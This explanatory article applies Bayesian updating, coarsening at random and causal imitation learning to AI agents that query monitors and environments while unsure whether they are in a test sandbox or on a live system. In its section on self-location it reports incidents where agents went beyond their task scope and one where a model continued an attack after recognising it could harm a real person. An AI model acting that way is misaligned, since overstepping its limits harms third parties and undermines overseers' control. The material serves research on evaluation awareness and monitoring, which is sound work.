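# How AI agents should update on replies to queries they or their monitors chose

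## Queries, replies and the process that selects them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works on a task by running commands, calling other software, sending messages and reading what comes back. It learns much of what it knows about its surroundings by asking. Both probability theory and the philosophy of beliefs about one's own place in the world bear on how far an answer should change its beliefs. The basic result is that what the agent should learn depends on the answer's content, how someone came to ask the question, what produced the answer, and whether a different answer would have reached the agent.

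Suppose the people who set a hacking exercise tell an agent that it is in a sealed test with no internet connection. Partway through, the agent sends a request to the address of a well-known outside server and gets an answer with what looks like a genuine security certificate. Either the test has a leak, or something inside the test is standing in for the server. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts how the company's Claude AI models met situations of this kind in 2026 and in some cases took the real internet for a simulation.

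A *query* is any act meant to obtain information, such as a network probe, a call to a software tool or a question to a person. A *reply* is whatever comes back, including an error message or silence. The *operator* is the person or organisation that set up the agent and its task. A *monitor* is a person or program that watches the agent and may question it or check its surroundings. A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to end. The agent in the example has made one query in the middle of a run and received one reply.

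To learn from the reply, the agent has to consider why the query was sent. The agent may probe an outside address whenever its target stops responding, the probe may have been in a setup script that the operator supplied, or a monitor may have ordered it. If monitors order connection checks mainly when they suspect a leak, the order is evidence that they suspect one, even before a reply arrives.

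The agent also has to consider what produced the reply. It could have come from the real server, an imitation of that server on another machine, a proxy (a relay that handles traffic on the agent's behalf), or a language model. When Anthropic replayed parts of the recorded runs over several steps, a Claude model wrote the tool outputs, so the agent under study was reading text that another model had written to look like a computer's response.

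A firewall may discard some replies before they reach the agent. A monitor may also block a query before it is sent. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a classifier judges proposed actions before they execute, and when it denies one, the agent receives a notice of the block and the reason. That reply comes from the monitor and carries little information about the server. The agent can also lose replies it has already received. In long runs, the software around a model compacts its context by replacing the earlier record with a summary, and Anthropic noticed abrupt shifts in one model's stated beliefs after such compactions.

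The *selection process* is the rule, known or unknown to the agent, that determined which query went out and whether its reply came through.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule fixes the size of the revision. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to another's. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a live system mean a probability of 75% when the only alternative is a sandbox (a sealed environment for running software without outside effects). In the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives, the rule is one multiplication:

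posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the agent's odds before the reply, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the reply under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent starts at even odds between a live system and a sandbox. The probability of getting an answer like the one it received is 0.9 if the system is live, since real servers sometimes fail, and 0.3 if it is a sandbox, since most sandboxes do not imitate outside servers. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds of a live system rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability from 50% to 75%.

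Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the update. Had they been 0.09 and 0.03, the reply would have been a surprise either way, and the agent would still have ended at 75%. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) points out that the overall probability of the reply cancels. Its worked example also shows how much the starting probability matters. A disease affects 0.5% of people, and a test comes out positive for 99% of the sick and 2% of the healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by about 50 but raises them only to about 1 to 4, so the patient is probably healthy. By the same arithmetic, if only one run in 200 were live, the agent's reply, with its ratio of 3, would raise the probability of a live system to about 1.5%.

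Some replies look impressive but have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that practice ranges for hacking commonly include realistic detail, so a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence that the agent has left the exercise. Such detail is probable whether or not the agent has left, so seeing it hardly changes the odds.

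The likelihood ratios of successive replies multiply. (Their logarithms add, and Arbital recommends using logarithms to get a better grasp of the strength of evidence.) Two replies with a ratio of 3 each would take even odds to 9:1, or 90%. But the agent must calculate the second ratio given the first reply. If it repeats the same request to the same server, a sandbox that imitated the server once will almost certainly do so again, just as a real server would answer again. The second ratio is then about 1, and the agent should stay at 75%. An agent that repeats one probe ten times and multiplies by 3 each time will become nearly certain from a single piece of evidence.

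### The observation model

The calculation so far took the query for granted. What the agent witnessed is a query going out and a reply arriving, and the probability of that whole event has two factors:

P(query, reply | hypothesis, history) = P(query | hypothesis, history) × P(reply | query, hypothesis, history)

The *observation model* gives the probability of each query and reply under each hypothesis, given the history, which is everything the agent had observed up to then. A process-aware update uses the product of the query's probability and the reply's probability given that query. A naive update uses only the content of the reply, as if the agent had found it to be true. It ignores the query's probability and often gets the reply's probability wrong.

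The agent receives text of the kind an outside server sends. Sandboxes produce such text with probability 0.3, and updating on it makes the agent 75% confident that the system is live. It is easy to get the reply factor wrong by treating the reply as the fact that an outside server answered. That fact has probability zero in a sealed sandbox, so an agent that updates on it will become certain that the system is live.

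The operator's statement that the agent had no internet access is also evidence, with its own observation model. Operators make such statements in nearly all sealed tests, and also in the occasional test that they have misconfigured but believe to be sealed. An agent that treats the statement as an established fact makes the same mistake in the opposite direction, because it must then conclude that any answer from outside comes from an imitation, however good the certificate.

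The general theory predates such AI agents. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) distinguish a "naive space", which lists only the possible states of the world, from a "sophisticated space" of all possible runs. In the example, the naive space contains only live and sandboxed, while the sophisticated space pairs each of them with every query and reply that might have occurred. They observe that being told something can carry more information than the fact that it is true, because the speaker might have chosen to say something else. The Monty Hall puzzle, about a game-show host who knows where the prize is, is the famous case. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) likewise holds that conditioning on evidence is sound, and that errors come from doing it in a space too small to represent how the evidence was produced.

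Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probe came from the operator's setup script, and that operators put such a probe into 60% of their sandboxes, to check that the seal holds, but into only 20% of their live systems. The query factor is then 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Seeing the script send the probe multiplies the odds of a live system by this factor, so the agent should lower its probability of a live system from 50% to 25% before any answer arrives. The answer then multiplies the odds by 3, which brings the probability back to 50%. An agent that updated only on the answer would report 75%.

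The reply factor should include the filter on replies, since a reply is whatever reaches the agent. Suppose a monitor on live systems intercepts half of all answers from outside, sandboxes have no such monitor, and an intercepted answer looks to the agent like silence. With even starting odds and the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the invented figures give the following results.

| What reaches the agent | Probability if live | Probability if sandboxed | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for live |
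|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer, no filter | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| Silence, no filter | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 12.5% |
| An answer, filter on live systems | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Silence, filter on live systems | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 44% |

Without the filter, silence is strong evidence for a sandbox, stronger than an answer is for a live system. The filter makes silence almost useless as evidence, so an agent that does not know about the filter will be far too confident.

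In practice the agent seldom has these numbers. Grünwald and Halpern admit that the probabilities in the larger space are often unclear, that it is sometimes unclear even what the space contains, and that the need for such a space may become apparent only after the information has arrived. *Robust Probability Updating* proposes rules for updating when the selection mechanism is unknown. The timing may be the worse problem for an AI agent, because if it builds its observation model after reading the reply, it can choose the probabilities to suit a conclusion. For example, if it decides that a sandbox would have given exactly this answer with probability 0.9, the ratio falls to 1 and the reply has no effect. Writing down both probabilities before sending the probe makes this harder to do.

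### Self-location and calibration

The hypotheses in the example are about the agent's own position. *Self-location* is an agent's belief about where it is, when it is or which run it is in, for instance a test or live use. Philosophers have long treated such beliefs as distinct from other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* retells John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can learn every fact in both books and still not know that he is the subject of the biography or that he is in that library. Likewise, an agent can know a lot about how companies build sandboxes and how the internet works without knowing which one it is connected to.

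Researchers study a form of this in language models, which they call evaluation awareness. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures both how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked and how often it mentions without being asked that it is in a test. The results can differ because a model may be able to recognize a test but never mention it.

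An error of self-location does more damage than an ordinary factual error. Suppose an agent believes that a server runs an old version of a program, but the server runs a new one. The agent tries an attack that works on the old version, and when the attack fails, it corrects its belief. Now suppose the agent believes that it is in a sandbox, but it is on a live system. Its actions keep succeeding, and it takes each success as what a well-made sandbox would produce. The agent uses its mistaken belief to set the reply factor for every later reply, so evidence that should correct the belief seems consistent with it.

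An agent's belief about whether its environment is real also changes which actions seem harmless. Publishing a malicious software package is part of the exercise if the package registry is a mock-up, but an attack on strangers if the registry is real. Anthropic concluded from its first review of the incidents that the line between an aligned action and a harmful one depends on the model's understanding of its situation.

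How strongly such beliefs affect behaviour is less clear. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes a run in which the model GLM 5.2 found its proxy broken, decided that it was in a constructed test of its capabilities, and went on to try hacks outside the scope of its task. The broken proxy was probably only modest evidence of a test, since proxies also break in ordinary use. According to the same study, awareness of being in a test is probably not the main explanation for what its agents did. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found the opposite association in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of those where it did not. However, the benchmark found no systematic influence on outcomes. Both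 patterns make sense, because an agent that believes it is in a test believes that nobody will get hurt, which could make it less careful, and that it is being graded, which could make it more careful. Even a correct belief does not guarantee restraint. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports a joint review in which the UK institute and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 carried on with an attack after recognising that it could harm a real person.

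*Calibration* is the agreement between an agent's stated probabilities and how often the stated things are true. When a calibrated agent puts the chance that a system is live at 75%, the system is live about three quarters of the time. A single answer cannot show whether an agent is calibrated. When asked at one point in its recorded run, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real third-party infrastructure at 5%, though Anthropic already knew that it was real. Even for a perfectly calibrated agent, the target would be real in about one in twenty such cases.

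Whether an agent is calibrated depends on which set of runs is counted. An agent that always gives a 5% chance that its target is real is calibrated across any set in which one target in twenty is real, although its operator learns nothing from this about the current run. Across a set of leaking tests, the same agent is badly wrong. It will seldom find this out, because most runs end without anyone telling it whether the target was real. The operator is better placed to check calibration, but only to the extent that its records are correct. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew of the open connection until the review in July 2026, and until then they would have recorded "this is a simulation" as the correct answer.

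## When the choice of query can be ignored

To make a process-aware update, an agent needs to know what its monitor could have said in situations that never arose, and how often it would have said each thing. To make a naive update, the agent needs only the content of the reply and its own prior probabilities. Because the naive update is much less work, it helps to know when both give the same answer.

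Grünwald and Halpern answer this by comparing updates in the naive space, which contains only the ways the world could be ("worlds"), with updates in the sophisticated space, which also contains the replies. In both spaces, the agent rules out whatever the reply excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the naive space, it rules out the worlds in which the content of the reply is false. The two updates differ only because, in the sophisticated space, the agent also rules out the cases in which the content is true but the monitor would have said something else.

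### A monitor that names a harmless host

The Monty Hall puzzle shows the difference with three worlds. Suppose a network has three hosts (computers). One is a production system, which real customers depend on, and the other two are harmless test machines. An agent has to run a disruptive test on two of the hosts and spare the production system. It considers each host equally likely to be the production system and picks host 1 to spare. It then asks a monitor that knows which host is the production system. The monitor always names a harmless host from the two that the agent didn't pick, and this time it names host 3. Should the agent still spare host 1, or switch to host 2?

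A naive update rules out host 3 and leaves hosts 1 and 2 at 1/2 each, so the agent has no reason to switch. The process-aware update also requires q, the probability that the monitor names host 3 when host 1 is the production system. In that case hosts 2 and 3 are both harmless, so the monitor can name either one. The sophisticated space then has four members.

| Production system | Monitor names | Probability |
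|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | Host 2 | (1 − q)/3 |
| Host 1 | Host 3 | q/3 |
| Host 2 | Host 3 | 1/3 |
| Host 3 | Host 2 | 1/3 |

Only two of the rows have the monitor naming host 3, so

P(host 1 is production | monitor names host 3) = (q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q/(1 + q)

If q is 1/2, host 1 has a 1/3 probability of being the production system, as in the standard Monty Hall problem. Host 2 is twice as likely, so the agent should switch. If q is 0, the monitor names host 3 only when it has to, so host 2 is certainly the production system. If q is 1, the monitor names host 3 whenever it can, and the probability for host 1 is 1/2, as in the naive update.

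The extreme values of q are realistic when the monitor is a program. It might check the hosts in numerical order and return the first harmless one that the agent did not pick. It would then name host 2 whenever host 2 is harmless, so q is 0, and a reply of "host 3" reveals that host 2 is the production system. If the program checks the hosts in reverse order, q is 1. A programmer could therefore change the right answer from 0 to 1/2 by reversing the sort order, probably without noticing.

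The agent should also consider the reply it did not get. If the monitor had named host 2 instead, the same calculation would give host 1 a probability of (1 − q)/(2 − q).

| q | Chance of hearing "host 3" | Host 1 after "host 3" | Host 1 after "host 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

In every row, the two posteriors average to 1/3 when weighted by how often each reply occurs, because an agent cannot expect a reply to move its belief in a particular direction. The naive update fails this test because it raises the probability for host 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever host the monitor names. An agent is updating wrongly if every possible reply would push its belief the same way, and it can check for this without knowing q.

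The three-prisoners puzzle has the same structure. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will be executed, and a does not know which two. He asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. He argues that the answer will tell him nothing about his own chances, since at least one of the others must die. Yet if he updates naively, his chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the story leaves out the probability that the jailer says "b" when both b and c are to die. No value of this probability makes the naive update right for both answers. The update is right for "b" only if the jailer always says "b" when he has the choice, and in that case "c" means that b will live and a will certainly die.

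### Coarsening at random

Statisticians call the general condition *coarsening at random*, and Heitjan and Rubin formulated it in 1991 for problems with incomplete data. The name refers to a process with two steps. The world is in one definite state, and some mechanism then passes on a coarser description, which narrows things down to a set of worlds that includes the true one. Let U be the set of worlds that a reply leaves open. When the monitor names host 3 as harmless, U contains the world where host 1 is the production system and the world where host 2 is. Naive and process-aware updates on a reply U agree exactly when

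P(reply U | w) = P(reply U | w′) for all worlds w and w′ in U

where worlds with a prior probability of zero do not count. In words, the agent must be equally likely to receive the reply in every world that the reply leaves open.

The proof that this is sufficient takes one line. Suppose the probability of the reply is the same positive number *a* in every world in U. It is zero in every other world, because the theorem assumes that replies are true. Bayes' rule then gives, for any world w in U,

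P(w | reply U) = a·P(w) / Σ a·P(w′) = P(w) / P(U) = P(w | U)

where the sum runs over the worlds w′ in U. The left side is the process-aware update and the right side is the naive one. Since *a* cancels, the agent does not need to know it. A monitor that gives a certain reply one time in a thousand satisfies the condition for that reply as long as the rate is the same throughout U.

The monitor in the three-host example cannot meet the condition for both replies. It names host 3 with probability q if host 1 is the production system and with probability 1 if host 2 is, so the condition holds for the reply "host 3" only when q is 1, and for the reply "host 2" only when q is 0.

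The theorem assumes that each reply is true and amounts to a set of worlds. Many replies an agent receives don't meet these assumptions, such as the answer to its probe of an outside server. If the agent takes that answer to mean only that such text arrived, both worlds remain open and a naive update leaves its probabilities unchanged, even though the likelihood ratio is 3. For a reply like this, coarsening at random means a likelihood ratio of 1. If the agent takes the answer to mean that an outside server answered, the reply may be false, and the theorem does not apply. Replies that state odds instead of ruling worlds out, as in the Judy Benjamin problem about a lost soldier and a radio message, need a stricter condition.

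### When the condition holds

The agent can ignore the monitor's habits entirely if no two possible replies overlap. Each world is then compatible with only one reply, which a truthful source must give with probability 1. The probability of the reply U is therefore 1 in every world in U, so the condition holds. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other arrangement guarantees the condition for every assignment of probabilities.

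A yes/no query that the operator fixed in advance fits this description, provided the answer always reaches the agent. Suppose the operator's script checks at the start of every run whether host 3 is the production system and prints the answer. The possible replies are "yes", which leaves only host 3, and "no", which leaves hosts 1 and 2. If the answer is no, the agent should put hosts 1 and 2 at 1/2 each. It has learned that host 3 is harmless, as it did from the monitor, but here the naive update is correct because the script would have checked host 3 whatever the truth was. The monitor chose host 3 because it knew host 3 was harmless.

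The condition is much harder to meet when replies overlap. Suppose there are only two possible replies, U₁ and U₂, and each sometimes occurs. In a world that is in U₁ but not in U₂, a truthful source must reply U₁ with probability 1. The condition requires this probability to be the same throughout U₁, so the source must also reply U₁ with probability 1 in the worlds that belong to both sets, and it never replies U₂ in those. But it does reply U₂ somewhere, so the probability of U₂ varies within U₂ and the condition fails. The only exceptions are when the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In the host example, the overlap is the world in which the agent's pick is the production system, so the agent would already have to be certain whether its pick is the production system.

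The choice of query can sometimes be ignored even when the possible replies overlap. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure in which someone chooses a sensor at random, independently of the state of the world, and reports its reading. Suppose a monitor that does not know which host is the production system tosses a coin to decide whether to inspect host 2 or host 3, then announces what it finds. The coin was equally likely to select host 3 whether the production system was host 1 or host 2, so if the monitor announces that host 3 is harmless, the naive answer of 1/2 is right. Unlike the monitor in the puzzle, this one could have announced that host 3 was the production system, and the agent learns something from its not doing so.

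They also extend the procedure to cover all cases of coarsening at random and no others. The person or program choosing the sensor may now discard some readings and draw again, but the chance of discarding a reading must be the same in every world. For example, a monitor might inspect one of the three hosts at random, start over if it finds the production system, and otherwise report that the host is harmless. It starts over with probability 1/3 wherever the production system is, so the naive update is correct. If the monitor instead draws only from hosts 2 and 3, to avoid commenting on the agent's pick, it never starts over when host 1 is the production system but starts over half the time when host 2 or 3 is. This is the Monty Hall monitor with q = 1/2, and the naive update fails because the chance of discarding depends on where the production system is.

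The same reasoning applies to missing replies. Silence by itself rules out no world, so it overlaps with every reply the agent might have received. If a network drops one reply in ten regardless of content, the agent learns nothing from silence and can take the replies that arrive at face value. Neither is true if a filter runs only on live systems or discards only alarming replies. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who drop out of a drug trial. Ignoring the dropouts is safe if the drug affected them as it affected everyone else, but Grünwald and Halpern mention a study in which physicians judged that it had not.

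The agent cannot test the condition by looking through its old replies. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that any pattern of replies is consistent with coarsening at random. Suppose half the replies in a log name host 2 and half name host 3. They could come from the Monty Hall monitor, for which the naive update is wrong, or from a network in which host 1 is always the production system, where the condition holds trivially. To distinguish these cases from the log, the agent would need a record of which host was the production system each time. Without one, it has to rely on what it knows about how the monitor works.

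### When the selection process is unknown

An agent often knows very little about the protocol that determines who says what. De Cooman and Zaffalon credit Shafer with the first serious treatment of the problem, in 1985, and he had already observed that in practice people do not always have such a protocol. An agent that does not want to guess at the protocol has two well-developed responses.

One option is to compute a range of probabilities instead of a single number. De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, make no assumption about the selection process. Their method amounts to applying Bayes' rule once for every process that could have produced the reply, and keeping the lowest and highest results. For the monitor that names host 3, q could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability that host 1 is the production system lies between 0 and 1/2. This interval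 is wide, but host 2 is at least as likely as host 1 for every value of q, so the agent should switch.

In De Cooman and Zaffalon's opening example, one person in a hundred has a disease, and a test identifies the sick and the healthy without error, but one patient's result is missing. A naive update leaves the patient 99% likely to be healthy. But the laboratory might lose only positive results, in which case the patient is certainly ill, or only negative ones, in which case the patient is certainly healthy. The probability of health could be anything from 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon prefer one action to another only if its expected value is higher under every process that could have lost the result. By that standard neither diagnosis is better, so the doctor can't choose between them. They regard this as the honest result. The remedy is to find out how results get lost, and that information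 can narrow the earlier conclusion but never contradict it.

An agent with an unreliable connection would often be in the doctor's position. Take the probe to an outside server again, with the same invented probabilities of an answer (0.9 if the system is live, 0.3 if it is sandboxed) and even starting odds. Suppose a filter may be discarding an unknown share of answers in either environment. After silence, the probability that the system is live is between 9% and 59%. After an answer, it could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the filter might block nearly everything on live systems and nothing in sandboxes, or the reverse.

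That last interval is hard to use as a guide to action. It is so wide because the method gives full weight to extreme filters, which would hide almost every answer from the agent in one of the two environments. If the agent can rule out filters that discard more than half of the answers, the probability of a live system given an answer narrows to between 60% and 86%. In practice, looking for a bound like this on the filtering is probably better than reporting the full interval.

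The other response is to assign each state a single probability, chosen to limit the expected penalty in the worst case. *Robust Probability Updating* treats the problem as a game. A sender sees the true state and picks any true message that the rules allow. The agent then states its probabilities, and a *loss function* assigns them a penalty once the true state is known. The agent chooses the probabilities that minimise its expected penalty against the worst possible sender.

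The paper's example is a fair die. The sender can say either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, and says the first. The naive update gives a 3 a probability of 1/4. Suppose the sender tosses a fair coin whenever both messages would be true. In 6,000 rolls, the sender will choose {1, 2, 3, 4} about 3,000 times, and about 500 of those rolls will be a 3, so the right probability is 1/6. Under logarithmic loss, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the truth, the worst-case rule gives the same answer without assuming a coin toss. It assigns 1/3 each to 1 and 2 and 1/6 each to 3 and 4. For the monitor and the three hosts, it assigns 1/3 to host 1 and 2/3 to host 2, as if q were 1/2.

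Few monitors try to be as unhelpful as possible, and the paper concedes that such senders are rare. It defends the rule on the grounds that the rule caps the expected penalty whatever the sender does, while any other rule risks a larger penalty. A Bayesian could also get the same numbers from a particular prior over the sender's habits, so the rule is compatible with ordinary updating.

A more awkward problem is that the answer can depend on the loss function. Suppose there are four hosts, in a version of one of the paper's examples. Hosts A and B each have a probability of 1/3 of being the production system, and hosts C and D each have 1/6. The monitor can say either "A or B" or "B, C or D". If it says "A or B", the worst-case probability for host B is 33% under logarithmic loss and about 38% under Brier loss, which penalises the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the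 truth. If it says "B, C or D", the figures for host B are 33% and 28%. An agent would therefore have to know what its probabilities are for before it could state them, which is strange if they are supposed to be beliefs.

In some problems, the worst-case sender is the same for every reasonably smooth loss function that treats all worlds alike. If the messages don't split into unconnected groups and no message lies wholly inside another, this result holds when each message leaves at most two worlds open. It also holds when the messages form a matroid, which includes every case where each message rules out exactly one world. For any other such set of messages, logarithmic and Brier loss have different worst-case senders under some prior. The result covers the monitor that names one harmless host, so the agent can treat 1/3 as its belief without first choosing a loss function. The result does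 not cover losses that treat worlds differently, for instance because knocking host 2 offline would do far more harm than knocking host 1 offline.

### What naive updating costs

*Robust Probability Updating* leaves open how much an agent loses in general by updating naively anyway, but the three-host example is small enough to work out. The table gives the average logarithmic penalty in bits over many rounds, counting both of the monitor's possible replies. Lower is better.

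| Rule | q = 0 | q = 1/2 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reply | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Naive update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case rule | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Process-aware update, q known | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The worst-case rule beats the naive update for every q, including q = 1, where the naive update is right about the reply "host 3" but wrong about "host 2". The margin is small because most of the benefit of a reply comes from ruling out worlds, which the naive update also does. Knowing q helps more than choosing the better of the two rules that don't use it, at least when q is near 0 or 1.

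Grünwald and Halpern suggest that an agent could ignore the reply. They claim that this does better than naive updating in many situations, but leave the demonstration to later work. It does badly here because the agent would still give host 3 a probability of 1/3 after learning that host 3 is harmless. But it would have the right probability for host 1, its own pick, so ignoring the reply could still make sense for an agent that only needs to know whether its pick is correct and suspects that the monitor chose carefully what to say.

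The best argument for naive updating is that modelling the process is sometimes infeasible. Grünwald and Halpern describe a program that tracks which of 100 people have a disease and receives statements such as "at least 7 people have the disease". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible worlds. The program may be unable even to remember the statements and check which worlds fit them all, and a full model of the process would also need the probability of every possible statement in each world. An agent that reads thousands of lines of output from software it did not write is in a similar position, because nobody can expect it to list everything the software might have printed.

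This argument proves less than it seems to, because the condition applies to one reply at a time. To update on the news that host 3 is harmless, the agent only has to compare how likely the monitor was to say this if host 1 is the production system with how likely it was if host 2 is. It can do that without the whole sophisticated space, and a rough answer is often enough. If the agent thinks only that the monitor was somewhat less likely to name host 3 when it had a choice, it can conclude that the probability of host 1 should end up below 1/2. For most lines of output, the agent will have no reason to think that the selection favoured one world over another, so it can update on them naively. It should save this comparison for replies from a source that knew the answer and could choose what to say.

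Small biases can still add up over many replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor's choice of what to pass on makes each reply 10% more likely on a live system than in a sandbox, apart from its content. An agent that ignores this bias makes a negligible error after one reply, but after 50, if the bias is independent each time, its odds of being on a live system rather than in a sandbox will be wrong by a factor of about 117.

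## Queries the agent chose itself

The monitors in the last section caused trouble because they had information the agent lacked, and that information affected what they said. An agent that picks its own queries avoids this problem as long as it remembers everything it has seen. Its choice of query then gives it no new information about its situation, so it can update on the replies alone.

### Why the choice cancels

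Suppose an agent picks each query by a rule that uses only the history it still holds and perhaps some randomness unconnected with its situation. The rule can be complicated or even biased. It may have the agent try a second server when the first is silent, or look only for signs of what it already believes. Given the history, the agent is equally likely to send a particular query whether the system is live or sandboxed, because the rule has nothing else to go on. Call this probability π. If the queries are q₁, q₂ and so on, and the replies are r₁, r₂ and so on, the probability of the whole record under a hypothesis H is

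P(record | H) = π(q₁) × P(r₁ | q₁, H) × π(q₂ | q₁, r₁) × P(r₂ | q₁, r₁, q₂, H) × …

The likelihood ratio is this product for a live system divided by the same product for a sandbox. Every π appears in both products and cancels, leaving only the ratios for the replies. The decision to stop asking also cancels, because the agent makes it by the same kind of rule.

This example uses the earlier invented probabilities of an answer, 0.9 on a live system and 0.3 in a sandbox, with even starting odds. It assumes that servers answer or fail independently. The agent probes one server, gets no answer, and therefore probes a second, which answers. The likelihood ratio is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.3) = 3/7, so the probability of a live system is 30%. The probability would be the same if the operator had fixed both probes in advance.

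Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, use this result without comment. They had people and language models play a version of Battleship in which one player asks yes/no questions about hidden ships and a partner who sees the board answers. After each answer, their ideal player multiplies the weight of every possible board by 1 − ε if the board fits the answer and by ε if it does not, where ε is the partner's error rate. The formula has no term for why the player asked the question and needs none, because the player chose the question based on the game so far.

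The proof assumes that the agent still has the history it used to choose the query. Suppose, with invented numbers, that odd address lookups appear on 40% of live systems and 10% of sandboxes, and that the agent checks a server's certificate only after seeing one. While the agent has a record of the lookup, the lookup multiplies the odds of a live system by 4 and the decision to check adds nothing. If the agent loses that record but keeps the record of the check, the check multiplies the odds by 4, because it implies that the agent saw an odd lookup. If the agent has both records and counts both, it counts one observation twice and multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 4.

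### Taking one's own choice as evidence

In that example, the agent could learn from its own past query because its earlier self knew more. A model trained to imitate better-informed people can make the same inference when it is not justified. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) and explain it with a problem about two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog.

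An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and what the boxes contained, but the records do not include what the expert knew. The prize is equally often in each box. Someone watching the expert open box 1 should conclude that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model chooses the box itself. Without information about where the prize is, it imitates the expert by picking each box half the time, and it happens to pick box 1. If it treats this pick as it would treat the expert's, it will assign probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box instead. When it opens box 1 and finds a frog, Bayes' rule doesn't define an update, because the model had given that observation zero probability.

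The correct calculation treats the pick as an *intervention*, a value that someone sets from outside instead of letting the usual causes set it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate interventions with a lawn sprinkler. How long a sprinkler has been running is evidence about the season, because the season affects how people use sprinklers. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season. The usual notation is do(a), and for the boxes it gives

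P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The pick has probability ½ wherever the prize is, so that factor cancels, as π did above. The model should expect a prize with probability ½ before it opens the box, then update on what it finds.

The mistake is more harmful when the model repeats it. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a gambler with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model imitates this expert and treats its own plays as the expert's. Each play of machine 3 then multiplies the odds of machine 3 over any other machine by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3, but the two factors together double them, so the model becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays it and loses.

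In one simulated run, machine 1 was the best, but the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Those results put the odds at about 20,000 to 1 against machine 3 being the best rather than machine 1. If the model also counted its own choices as evidence, it would put the odds at about 30 billion to 1 in favour of machine 3. Two of the three runs that counted choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine, while all three that treated past plays as interventions ended up mostly playing the right one. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows that the model gets stuck because its own choices outweigh its losses.

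Language models are exposed to this problem because they learn from text whose writers often knew things they left out. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that engineers in the training data ran a destructive command in 90% of the sandboxes where it came up and on 10% of the live systems. An agent that imitates them, and thinks it is equally likely to be in a sandbox or on a live system, will run the command half the time. If it then reads its own command as if an engineer had typed it, it will become 90% confident that it is in a sandbox, even though it has no new evidence about where it is.

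Ortega and colleagues propose correcting the mistake with a training method called counterfactual teaching. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the actions the expert might take and draws its own action from those probabilities. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals the action it would have taken. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, but not for the action the model drew. Because the model's actions stay in its history but often differ from the expert's, it learns not to treat its own actions as evidence about the hidden facts. The training penalises bad predictions of the environment's replies in the ordinary way.

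This requires an expert who is present throughout. With recordings alone, training fails once the model acts differently from the recorded expert. The rest of the recording no longer follows from the model's action, and another recording that starts with that action may come from a case with different hidden facts. More recordings do not help. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem and thought that any solution would need assumptions about the hidden facts. Later work makes such assumptions. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) trains a second model to infer the hidden variable from the expert's recordings, which the imitator then uses while acting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to hidden variables that change over time and that the expert only partly knows.

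Conditioning on its own actions does a model no harm if no hidden fact affects both the expert's actions and what happens next, or if the model can see that fact. For example, an agent that has been reliably told that the machine is a sandbox will not learn anything false from its own commands. The effect is also small when the replies soon reveal the hidden fact. None of these conditions holds for an agent that can't tell a good sandbox from a live system.

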